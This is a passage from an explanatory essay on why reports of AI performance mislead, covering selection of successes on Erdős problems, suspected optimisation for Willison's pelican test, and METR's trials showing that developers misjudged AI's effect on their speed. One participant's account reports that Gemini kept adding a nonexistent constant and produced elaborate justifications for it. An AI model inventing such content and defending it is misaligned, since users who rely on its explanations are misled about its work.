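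Mathematicians have the same problem with reports of AI's successes. AI companies and hobbyists have been trying to solve the hundreds of open problems left by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in a post that people whose AI makes no progress have little incentive to report it, and that such reports are less likely to go viral. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes him from a lecture that year: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Early in 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro's solution of one Erdős problem was attracting attention, two researchers started a database that included failed attempts. It showed a success rate of only 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

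A success rate can also have the wrong denominator. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screened 700 conjectures that a website listed as open, and human experts then evaluated the results and counted 13 as addressed. In eight of those 13 cases, the AI had found an existing solution in the literature, so 13 in 700 isn't the rate at which it proved open conjectures. Those eight weren't open, and nobody had checked how many of the other conjectures on the list were.

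### Cases that developers fix first

Developers can also improve a system in the places where prominent users test it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must be ready to take over. On 9 July 2024 Business Insider reported that Tesla had been optimising the system for routes driven by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and by influencers who make videos about it. The report relied on more than a dozen current and former employees, all but one of them anonymous. According to Electrek's summary, *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself, influencers* (2024), they said Tesla meticulously scrutinised clips from Musk's cars and gave "VIP" treatment to data from well-known YouTubers. Electrek adds that observers already knew Tesla sent test cars along popular creators' routes.

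Accounts from this many insiders are good evidence that the practice existed, but they don't establish how much better the car became on those routes. Electrek's writer had suspected a more ordinary cause, that Tesla trained mostly on US west coast roads. Engineers also normally fix what prominent customers complain about, so Tesla's staff may not have meant to mislead anyone.

Counting every trip doesn't remove this distortion. Suppose engineers have focused on a YouTuber's route and reduced serious failures there to one per million miles, while the car still has one per 50,000 miles everywhere else. He could publish every drive, including the failures, and viewers would correctly conclude that the car is ready for his route but overestimate its reliability on theirs. The size of their error depends on whether the fixes carry over, since work on one awkward left turn might improve left turns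 everywhere or only that one.

Many people suspect AI companies of doing something similar with Willison's pelican. He asks each new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle as an SVG, a picture the model produces by writing code for the shapes. The companies certainly know about the test. Willison noted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's Gemini models, promoted the model in February 2026 with a video that included an animated pelican on a bicycle. In November a Google demonstration game let players explore the company's campus as a pelican on a bike.

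Readers ask Willison how he knows that companies don't train for his test. His main answer, in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), is that they would get caught, because a model trained only on pelicans riding bicycles would do noticeably worse with other animals on other vehicles.

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, tested whether AI companies had optimized their models to draw a pelican on a bicycle. He combined eight animals with six vehicles and had seven models draw each of the 48 combinations three times, for 1,008 drawings. Another model scored them. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd, but this doesn't rule out optimization, because pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw. Castillo therefore estimated the difficulty of each combination and looked for companies whose models did unusually well on pelicans, on bicycles or on the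 two together. One of the 21 comparisons was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce.

He could have missed small effects, because the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points on a five-point scale and he relied on a single AI judge. His method also can't detect whether a company trained its models to draw SVGs in general, because that would improve all 48 combinations at once. Willison wrote in an October 2026 entry in his *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* archive that Google's staff have done this, and that Google is the only company where he knows staff worked on SVG specifically.

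For someone choosing a model, it matters more whether a better pelican drawing still indicates a better model, and that can change even if nobody cheats. Willison thought for a long time that the quality of the drawings roughly matched the quality of the models. Then in April 2026 a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 small enough to run on his laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7. He briefly suspected that Alibaba had trained for the test, so he tried one of his secret backups, a flamingo on a unicycle, and preferred Qwen's drawing again. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (2026), Willison doubts very much that the laptop model is the more useful of the two, and concludes that the loose connection between pelicans and usefulness "has been broken".

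### The best few per cent

Some people argue more broadly that public impressions of AI are based on only the best few per cent of its results. Companies demonstrate their best examples, journalists write about what is new, and users share what astonishes them. Readers then treat these results as normal and expect AI to perform that well every day. Better models wouldn't fix this, because their most surprising results would still get the most attention.

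If someone makes n attempts and publishes the best one, that result will on average beat n/(n + 1) of all possible results. The best of 99 attempts is therefore at about the 99th percentile. Gwern kept one GPT-2 poem in every 50 to 100, so he was publishing at roughly that level if he kept the best of each batch. With GPT-3 he kept one in three to five, or roughly the 75th to 83rd percentile. What people publish can therefore get closer to the typical result as models improve.

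A benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom provides a better test. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, and Bloom is the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website. They used a fixed list of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, and an attempt counted only if the Lean proof checker accepted its proof or disproof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models settled none. Anyone who had heard only about the two successes would have judged Astra by its best 3% of attempts, as the argument predicts.

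Astra repeated both results, though. Over further attempts, some with larger budgets, it disproved the conjecture in problem 74 six times out of six and proved the one in problem 126 four times out of four. It settled three others in some attempts but not all. In 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, it settled none. The best few per cent were mostly problems that Astra could solve nearly every time, rather than rare successes on problems it usually failed. A reported success is therefore more useful to someone with a very similar problem, who can expect it to happen again, but no more useful to anyone else.

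The failures also went out of date quickly. By the end of October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page recorded that a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs had solved many of the 68 problems. In September, Astra's two successes were a better guide to what AI would soon be able to do than its 66 failures. The "99th percentile" argument is strongest as a warning about what a system will reliably do now, and much weaker as a reason to expect slow progress.

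The benchmark shows that announced successes can come from a small share of problems, but it doesn't measure what the public believes. Readers may already allow for this selection, and they also hear about striking failures, which come from the other end of the range.

### Selection against AI

Critics who collect only failures make the same mistake as the owners' club. A critic could almost certainly make a video of five serious failures from the 1,000 drivers even if the car is ready. The video would look damning, but it should lower a reader's belief that the car is ready only from 20% to 19.5%. To be more informative, the critic would have to report every trip, just as Davis reported all his GPT-3 questions.

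Users can also unintentionally make AI look less capable by giving it mostly hard tasks. A programmer who does the easy jobs herself and turns to an agent only when she is stuck will see it fail often. Appel and colleagues found that Claude succeeded less often in countries where users wrote more sophisticated prompts, possibly because those users attempted harder tasks. They also warn that a better model might show no higher success rate in their data if people give it harder work. Someone who has used AI every day for two years and says that it still fails as often as it used to may be right about the failure rate but miss that the AI has improved, because their tasks have become harder.

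The 68 Erdős problems are also a selected group. Bloom chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting among those still open in August 2026. AI had already solved several others by then, including the unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem that an OpenAI model disproved in May. Astra's 3% is therefore its score on hard problems that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and its success rate on Erdős problems as a whole could be considerably higher.

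## Do money and prior belief change what users report?

Shumer is an AI founder and investor, so he stands to gain if readers believe his essay. Reports like his are not necessarily advertising, though, because someone with a stake might praise a system for several reasons. He might be deliberately promoting a system he knows is worse than he says. He might be engaged in **motivated reasoning**, which means weighing evidence, often unknowingly, in favour of a conclusion one wants to reach. Or he might have tried the system, judged it to be good, and invested for that reason.

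If someone judged the technology honestly before investing in it, the investment doesn't undermine that judgment, but it isn't further evidence either. A founder who liked the technology so much that he quit his job has still made only one judgment about it. People who try AI and find it useless also seldom start AI companies, so founders would be mostly enthusiastic even if money had never influenced any of them.

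### How people come to believe what they want

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Their wishes affect which facts they remember and which standards of evidence they apply. For example, students who want to expect good grades may recall more of their successes than their failures, and feel objective because the successes really happened.

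In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risks as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had the same background beliefs about caffeine. These results are hard to explain unless wanting the article to be wrong affected how the women judged it.

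Kunda also describes research showing that people are more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits than on clear ones. They are less likely to do so when researchers give them a specific definition of the trait.

AI output is often ambiguous in this way. Suppose a chatbot drafts a contract that is well organised but omits a clause the client needs. An investor can call it an excellent first draft, and a lawyer who dislikes AI can call the same draft unusable. They can also explain away results that don't fit their views. The investor can blame a failure on the prompt, and the lawyer can attribute a success to memorization. Both explanations are sometimes correct, as GPT-3's early users found, which makes them easy to believe when they aren't. It is much harder to deceive yourself about how many tests an agent passed.

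Judging evidence unevenly doesn't prove a motive, though. In a 1979 experiment that Kunda discusses, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Each group was more critical of the methods of the study it disagreed with. Kunda acknowledges that prior belief could explain this, because a result seems less plausible to anyone who had reasons to expect the opposite. A programmer who has spent three years watching chatbots invent functions isn't necessarily biased if she checks a positive review more carefully than a negative one.

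### When chance decides who pays

Researchers can separate motive from prior belief by assigning people a stake at random. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, describe doing this with expert witnesses in US courts, where each side hires its own. They wanted to know whether lawyers choose experts who already favor their side, or whether experts begin to favor a side after it hires them.

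*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists were paid to score how dangerous offenders were. They all reviewed the same four files, but each was randomly led to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a psychology experiment. Not every expert was biased. In follow-up surveys, the experts recognised the problem in general but often failed to see it in themselves.

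The effect was stronger on the less standardised of the two scoring tools, as Otzipka and Volbert (2026) note in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. That fits Kunda's account. In their own experiment, Otzipka and Volbert randomly assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students to a side in a child abuse case. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the sides, but the evidence participants emphasised did, in the direction that suited their supposed client. A structured method for comparing hypotheses made no significant difference.

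Experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found 18 who would take death-penalty cases from the defence but not from the prosecution. As a group, these 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the other respondents. Similarly, people with a stake in AI could have been enthusiastic about it before they had money in it and become more so afterwards.

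### Sponsored research

Medicine has the most evidence on how interests affect published conclusions. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies funded in other ways, and it pooled some of these papers for each estimate. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). They were only 0.83 times as likely to reach conclusions that matched their own results. This last figure is the most relevant to motivated reasoning because it concerns how researchers described numbers they already had.

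These ratios are modest. If 60 in 100 independent studies favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 76 in 100 sponsored ones do. If the two groups of studies are otherwise alike, most of those 76 would have been favourable without sponsorship. They may not be alike, since companies can choose to test the products they expect to do well. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks for bias and were better at hiding from participants and researchers who had received which treatment, so a reader looking for sloppy methods would have missed the difference.

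A personal-use report has no protocol that limits what its author can report, so a stake could have a larger effect. The closest medical comparison is the opinion piece. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020) examined conflicts of interest, meaning stakes that could influence professional judgment. Opinion pieces by authors with financial conflicts were 2.62 times as likely to recommend the product, but the confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 7.55, so there could be no effect or a much larger one. Across all four document types reviewed, the ratio was 1.26.

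### Attitudes and ratings of AI output

Experiments on AI have mostly examined people's attitudes, not their investments. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read one of two very short stories, both written by Anthropic's Claude. Readers saw a human author's name, Claude's name, or no author. On average, the label made no reliable difference to the ratings. But when it named Claude, readers one standard deviation more positive about AI were 1.17 points more willing to recommend the story on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.39 points when it named a human.

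Readers who disliked AI preferred the stories with a human name on them, while readers who liked AI showed little or no preference. The stories were the same under both labels, so their quality can't explain the preference. In this experiment, the bias came mostly from the sceptics. But the researchers measured attitudes with a single question, and liking a story is more subjective than judging whether code runs.

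Attitude seems to matter less when the texts themselves differ. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate relationship advice written by humans or GPT-4. In the first of two experiments, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.02 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.58 for the human advice, and it scored higher whichever author the label named. Attitudes to AI influenced the ratings only modestly.

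Use can also correct an expectation. In an experiment reported in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected a computer mouse to perform better when they were falsely told that AI supported it, but after using it they rated it no higher. A mouse gives immediate feedback, however, while the consequences of a bad contract may take years to appear.

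In surveys, people's views of AI vary with their jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that US executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.3% over three years, while employees expected 0.9%. Executives used AI for 1.7 hours a week and employees for 1.8, so greater use doesn't explain the executives' higher expectations. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), 60% of leaders who used AI regularly said it saved them at least eight hours a week, compared with 42% of frontline office staff. Leaders may want to believe in tools they chose to buy, but they also do different work, which AI may be better at. These surveys can't separate the two explanations.

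### The weight of an interested report

Suppose an investor in an AI company would call its agent "ready" 99% of the time if it is ready, and 90% of the time if it isn't. His endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, so it barely raises the odds that the agent is ready. But he would say "not ready" only 1% of the time if the agent is ready and 10% of the time if it isn't, so that report has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and cuts those odds to a tenth.

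The table adds a sceptic with the opposite bias, who says "not ready" 99% of the time when that is true and 90% of the time when it is false, and a disinterested user who is right 80% of the time in both cases. All the numbers are invented.

| Who reports | Verdict | Likelihood ratio for "ready" | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | "Ready" | 1.1 | 22% |
| Investor | "Not ready" | 0.1 | 2.4% |
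| Committed sceptic | "Not ready" | 0.91 | 19% |
| Committed sceptic | "Ready" | 10 | 71% |
| Disinterested user | "Ready" | 4 | 50% |
| Disinterested user | "Not ready" | 0.25 | 5.9% |

Lawyers call the surprising verdicts "statements against interest". Marcus is known for criticising language models, so his concession about the newest ones is better evidence than another complaint would be. Dogan, the Google engineer, praised a coding agent made by Anthropic, a competitor. Her praise went against Google's interest on whose agent is best, but not on whether AI coding works, because Google sells AI coding tools too.

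Some admissions seem to go against the speaker's interests but do not. A founder who calls last year's model useless may be advertising this year's. A critic can concede a minor point to seem fair. A disappointed investor will often say nothing, so readers may never see the most informative negative report.

Sceptics can have personal stakes as well as financial ones. Software engineers in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described AI taking over the work they had built their professional identity on, and one complained that it was "taking away all the fun parts". An engineer who feels that way has a reason to find fault with AI's code, though the faults may be real. There is little evidence on how much such interests matter. Cochrane found one relevant study, in which guidelines with radiologists among their authors were 2.10 times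 as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, but it covered only 12 guidelines and the result was uncertain (0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists also know more about screening than most doctors do, so even a real difference might reflect expertise rather than bias.

### Replies from people with a stake

People with a stake in AI often reply that they have the best access and the most hours of use. That is frequently true, and it makes them good witnesses to what a system can do, but also unusual users. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses* (2026), a review of AI for diagnosing fungal infections, warns that when developers test their own tool, they measure it at its "expert-user ceiling". Errors that the developers avoided through familiarity reappear when ordinary clinicians use it. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) reports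 a similar gap for questionnaires that predict reoffending. Their predictions had a correlation with actual reoffending of 0.37 in studies by the questionnaires' own designers and 0.28 in independent studies. The designers may have been biased or may just have used the questionnaires better, but either way, other users should expect the lower figure.

They also point out that they lose money if they are wrong. This argument is strong for private decisions, because an investor choosing whether to buy wants an accurate answer, as does a drug company deciding which compound to put through an expensive human trial. That incentive may help explain why *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, which compared animal experiments on these cholesterol drugs, found smaller estimated benefits in the industry-sponsored studies.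 Even so, 18 of the 19 studies with industry money reached conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 without it. The argument is weaker for public statements, because an investor who already owns the shares gains from other people's optimism and may be able to sell before a rare failure shows that he was wrong.

Their best reply is that rejecting a claim because of its source is a fallacy. That is true when readers can check the evidence themselves, as they can with the spanning-tree proof. But someone who says an agent is "usually perfect" is asking readers to rely on his judgment, so it is fair to ask what might have influenced it. A stake can bring the likelihood ratio close to 1, but it doesn't turn praise into evidence against the product. Ignoring everyone with a stake would also exclude much of the evidence. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical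 device*, which covered AI products that analyse eye images, only 50 of 131 studies were independent of the manufacturer.

### What paying for a tool shows

Someone who pays for an AI tool every month with their own money probably finds it valuable, and paying is harder to fake than a stated opinion. But the tool may still be unreliable.

Suppose a programmer pays $200 a month for an agent and gives it 40 jobs. Each success saves her an hour, worth $50, and each failure wastes 15 minutes, worth $12.50. If the agent fails half the time, she gains $1,000 from the successes and loses $250 on the failures, which leaves her $550 ahead after the subscription. She would break even at a success rate of 28%, so her payment shows only that she thinks the agent succeeds more often than that. If a failure could cost her $10,000, the same payment would imply much more confidence, provided she had considered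 the risk.

The same applies to costlier choices, such as turning down paid work that would mean going without AI. An employer's payment shows even less about the user's opinion, because the person who approved it may never have opened the tool. Companies can also keep buying while the benefits remain unclear. In the summer of 2026, Just Capital's *Quarterly AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of corporate leaders still expected AI to be good for society within five years. It also noted reports that companies which had rushed to adopt AI faced rapidly rising costs and uncertain productivity gains.

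Paying can also give users a motive to judge a tool favorably. In the experiments Kunda reviews, people who freely did something with foreseeable bad consequences tended to change their attitudes to avoid looking foolish to themselves. A subscriber who has persuaded her team to switch has a similar reason to decide that the tool is good. Her renewal a year later is better evidence than her first payment, because by then she has seen more of the tool's failures. A cancellation would be more informative than either.

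How people use an AI system is better evidence of its reliability when they would be harmed by its failures. A company that lets an agent change its live database without review is risking far more than a subscription fee, so it must think serious failures are rare. It could still be wrong, especially if its confidence comes from only a few months without a serious failure.

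## Can skilled users tell how much AI helps them?

Even a user with no money or pride at stake can misjudge how much AI helps. Experience usually improves judgment, but mainly on questions where people find out when they were wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They mostly agreed, though they had expected not to. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how confident people go wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options.

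Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that some cues reliably go with some outcomes, and the expert needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions, as do nurses on newborn wards, some of whom could detect infections before the blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public cue to a share's future price should already be reflected in the price. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so his hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease himself.

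AI use meets these conditions for some judgments but not others. A programmer who asks for a function and runs it usually learns within a minute whether it works. After a few hundred requests, she may have a good sense of which ones will go well, though some of that knowledge goes out of date when a new model arrives. The same request can also produce different results, but she can still learn from them, just as people become good at poker even though any hand can lose.

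She gets no such feedback on how much time AI saves her, because she never sees the same job done without it. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at only some parts of their work, such as auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices but may be much worse at spotting fraud. Their skilled and unskilled judgments can feel equally certain. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and was convinced he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

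### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

In the first half of 2025, METR tested how well programmers could judge how much AI helped them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years, so they were unusually well qualified to judge whether a tool helped with that code.

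Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether to allow AI for each job. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their hours. Because they had described each job before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look fast by giving it easier work. They finished 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without.

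Jobs took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine learning researchers predicting 38%.

The same developers were quite good at predicting how long their jobs would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Kahneman and Klein's conditions would lead us to expect this, because the developers had years of feedback on how long jobs take but none on how much difference AI makes.

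The slowdown itself is weak evidence about current AI, because the models are long out of date, there were only 16 developers, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also warned that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The gap between what the developers believed and what the study measured is a more reliable finding. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers' estimate after the study was wrong by 22 percentage points. METR considered leading its announcement with this gap, because the evidence for it was stronger and it seemed more likely to hold in other settings.

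### Why slower work felt faster

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add. The projects were also large and complicated, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay. It was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer said he had wasted at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem before discarding the changes and solving it himself.

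The fifth explanation is that the developers were too optimistic about AI. Developers who believed it saved them 20% of their time had no reason to stop using it. They were free to work without it, so anyone who could tell when it was slowing them down should have stopped, and the tasks with AI allowed should have taken no longer than the others. The study was too small to separate the five explanations, so the evidence for each is only suggestive.

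Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used it before were slowed down about as much as the rest, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They couldn't rule out that developers with much more practice would have done better.

One participant later wrote about his 19 jobs, nine of them with AI, on a million-line project that imitates a web browser. He expected one of the AI jobs to take half an hour, but it took more than four hours. The agent ignored the project's conventions despite plenty of examples in neighbouring folders, and it got stuck in loops over trivial formatting errors. Google's Gemini kept adding a constant that doesn't exist in the web standard he was implementing, and generated elaborate justifications for it. Yet he sometimes found the work more engaging with AI, because getting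 an agent to write dozens of similar tests was like a game. Looking back through his notes, he wasn't surprised that AI had slowed him down even though it had felt faster. He also warned against reading much into any single job, because some of his forecasts for jobs without AI were badly wrong too.

His account fits *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), which suggests that AI-assisted work may feel easy partly because people think less hard, whether or not they work efficiently. When AI was allowed, METR's developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible on screen. If people judge time partly by effort, an easy two hours could seem shorter than a hard hour and forty minutes. But not every developer found the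 work easier with AI, and one reported no difference in effort.

Some people might also prefer two hours of easy work to a shorter stretch of harder work. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. It may have been worth using even if they were mistaken in thinking it saved them time.

Users may also miss drawbacks that appear later. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* describes an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which people with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people whose AI use was more structured. When they later had to maintain software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the others. *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), describes a January 2026 trial by Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior engineers did exercises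 with or without AI. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of their understanding. In both experiments, a user who reported on the AI as soon as the code worked would have left out the main drawback.

AI use can also create more work for colleagues. Michels and colleagues cite data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of software teams. Completed tasks rose by 33.7%, but the time spent reviewing code rose by 441%. A developer could honestly report getting more done without counting the extra time a colleague spent reviewing the code. The figures are Faros AI's own, and they can't establish that AI caused either change.

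### A trial without the best cases

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February. In the table, a negative number means tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Time for a 100-minute job |
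|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

The minus sign in −18% indicates a speedup, about the same size as the original slowdown, but Michels and colleagues treat the result as if it repeated that slowdown. Both of the later intervals include zero, so taken at face value, neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

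METR advises against taking the results of its later study at face value. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, because it would be painful to be randomly assigned to do them without AI.

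For example, suppose a developer has 100 jobs that would each take the same time without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of them and by half on the other 30, so it saves 18.5% overall. If she withholds those 30 from the trial, it will measure a saving of only 5%. Recruiting thousands more developers who did the same would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

The study had other problems too. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. One developer completed none of the jobs assigned to be done without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long either job had taken.

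METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers in early 2026 were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier. This argument relies partly on the developers' expectations, which had been badly wrong in the first trial. If developers can't tell which tasks AI will speed up, withholding the tasks they expect it to speed up most shouldn't bias the result much.

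Developers in METR's late 2025 experiment seem to have had some idea of where AI would help them most, even if they exaggerated how much. In an outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speedup across all the tasks in METR's data. The speedup was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This evidence is thin, because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting and didn't calculate margins of error. TFD also estimated that the overall speedup would be about 20% under the deliberately generous assumption that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data and resembled the best cases in it.

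In this case, a selection effect distorted the systematic evaluation, and the users' reports were right about the direction. Someone who dismissed the developers' enthusiasm and trusted the 4% figure would probably have underestimated how much AI was helping them. The developers' own estimates could still be wrong, though. METR says that some reported very high speedups, and its first trial is a good reason to doubt those estimates.

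Developers in both trials said that AI made them faster, though it was slowing them down in early 2025 and probably speeding them up a year later. If they would say this in either case, it is little evidence that AI saves them time (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). But by the second trial they had become less willing to accept paid work that meant going without AI, and had started to withhold their best tasks from random assignment. Lower pay explains part of this change, and enjoyment may too. One of the original developers, invited back for the second trial, was torn because "I really like using AI!" Even so, a change in what users will give up is better evidence that the tools have changed than an opinion that stays the same.

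### Faster at what?

People can also be right about speed and still give a misleading impression of how much AI helps. In May 2026 METR reported on a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics, other researchers and founders. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. But when METR asked in three ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

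Both answers can be correct. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 30 of them on analysis, which AI doesn't speed up, and 10 having AI build interactive charts that would have taken her 90 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 120 hours, so she can truthfully say she is three times as fast. But she would never have spent 90 hours on charts. If the charts are worth as much to her as another 30 hours of analysis, she has produced the equivalent of 60 hours of analysis in 40, and her week's work is 1.5 times as valuable as it would have been without AI.

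An employer or investor usually cares more about the value of the work AI helps with than about how fast it gets done, but METR suspects that people asked about productivity tend to answer in terms of speed. The two can differ because AI makes some jobs so easy that people start doing them, and these are usually jobs they didn't think worth the trouble before. Dogan's report that an agent rebuilt a year's work in an hour is a claim about speed, and the agent produced a toy version. Speed is also easier to estimate than value, because a person can at least picture doing the same job by hand.

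The respondents could also be wrong about value. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results don't contradict each other, because they mostly come from different people doing different work, but the slowdown makes the 1.3 estimate look doubtful. Answers to the three value questions were moderately correlated, which suggests people weren't answering at random, although one mistaken impression could lead someone to give three consistent wrong answers.

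METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial and corrected for people's tendency to overestimate AI's help. If so, their answers would be the most accurate. They might equally have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but it has an interest in believing that its staff are well calibrated.

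METR also checked the claims of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described tasks that didn't match what METR thought agents could do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in quantity or speed, not in value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge. So METR couldn't confirm any of the seven people's claims, though it had no fixed procedure for checking them and acknowledged that its researchers' biases could have affected the results.

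Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, so the survey is a poor guide to technical workers in general. It is more useful as a reason to be cautious about any single figure, since the same people gave answers from 1.4 to 3 depending on the question.

### Beliefs and measurements in other studies

METR knows of only one field experiment, its own first trial, that compared people's estimates of AI's effect with the effect measured in the same people. Most other comparisons are between one group's opinions and another group's results.

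*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and counted the positive and negative results on productivity. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative. Of those based on objective measures, such as completion times, 55% were positive and 14% negative. Perceptions were more favourable than the measurements, but usually in the same direction. The difference is less certain than it looks because some papers contributed several results, which the statistical tests treated as independent.

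Part of the difference may come from how researchers word their questions. Wittig and colleagues give the example of asking developers whether they agree that "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Developers whom AI slows down and those it doesn't affect can only disagree, so the survey can't record harm. But five of the eight results on the quality of the AI itself were negative, mostly because of inaccurate output. Users can apparently notice an AI's mistakes and still believe, perhaps often correctly, that it saves them time.

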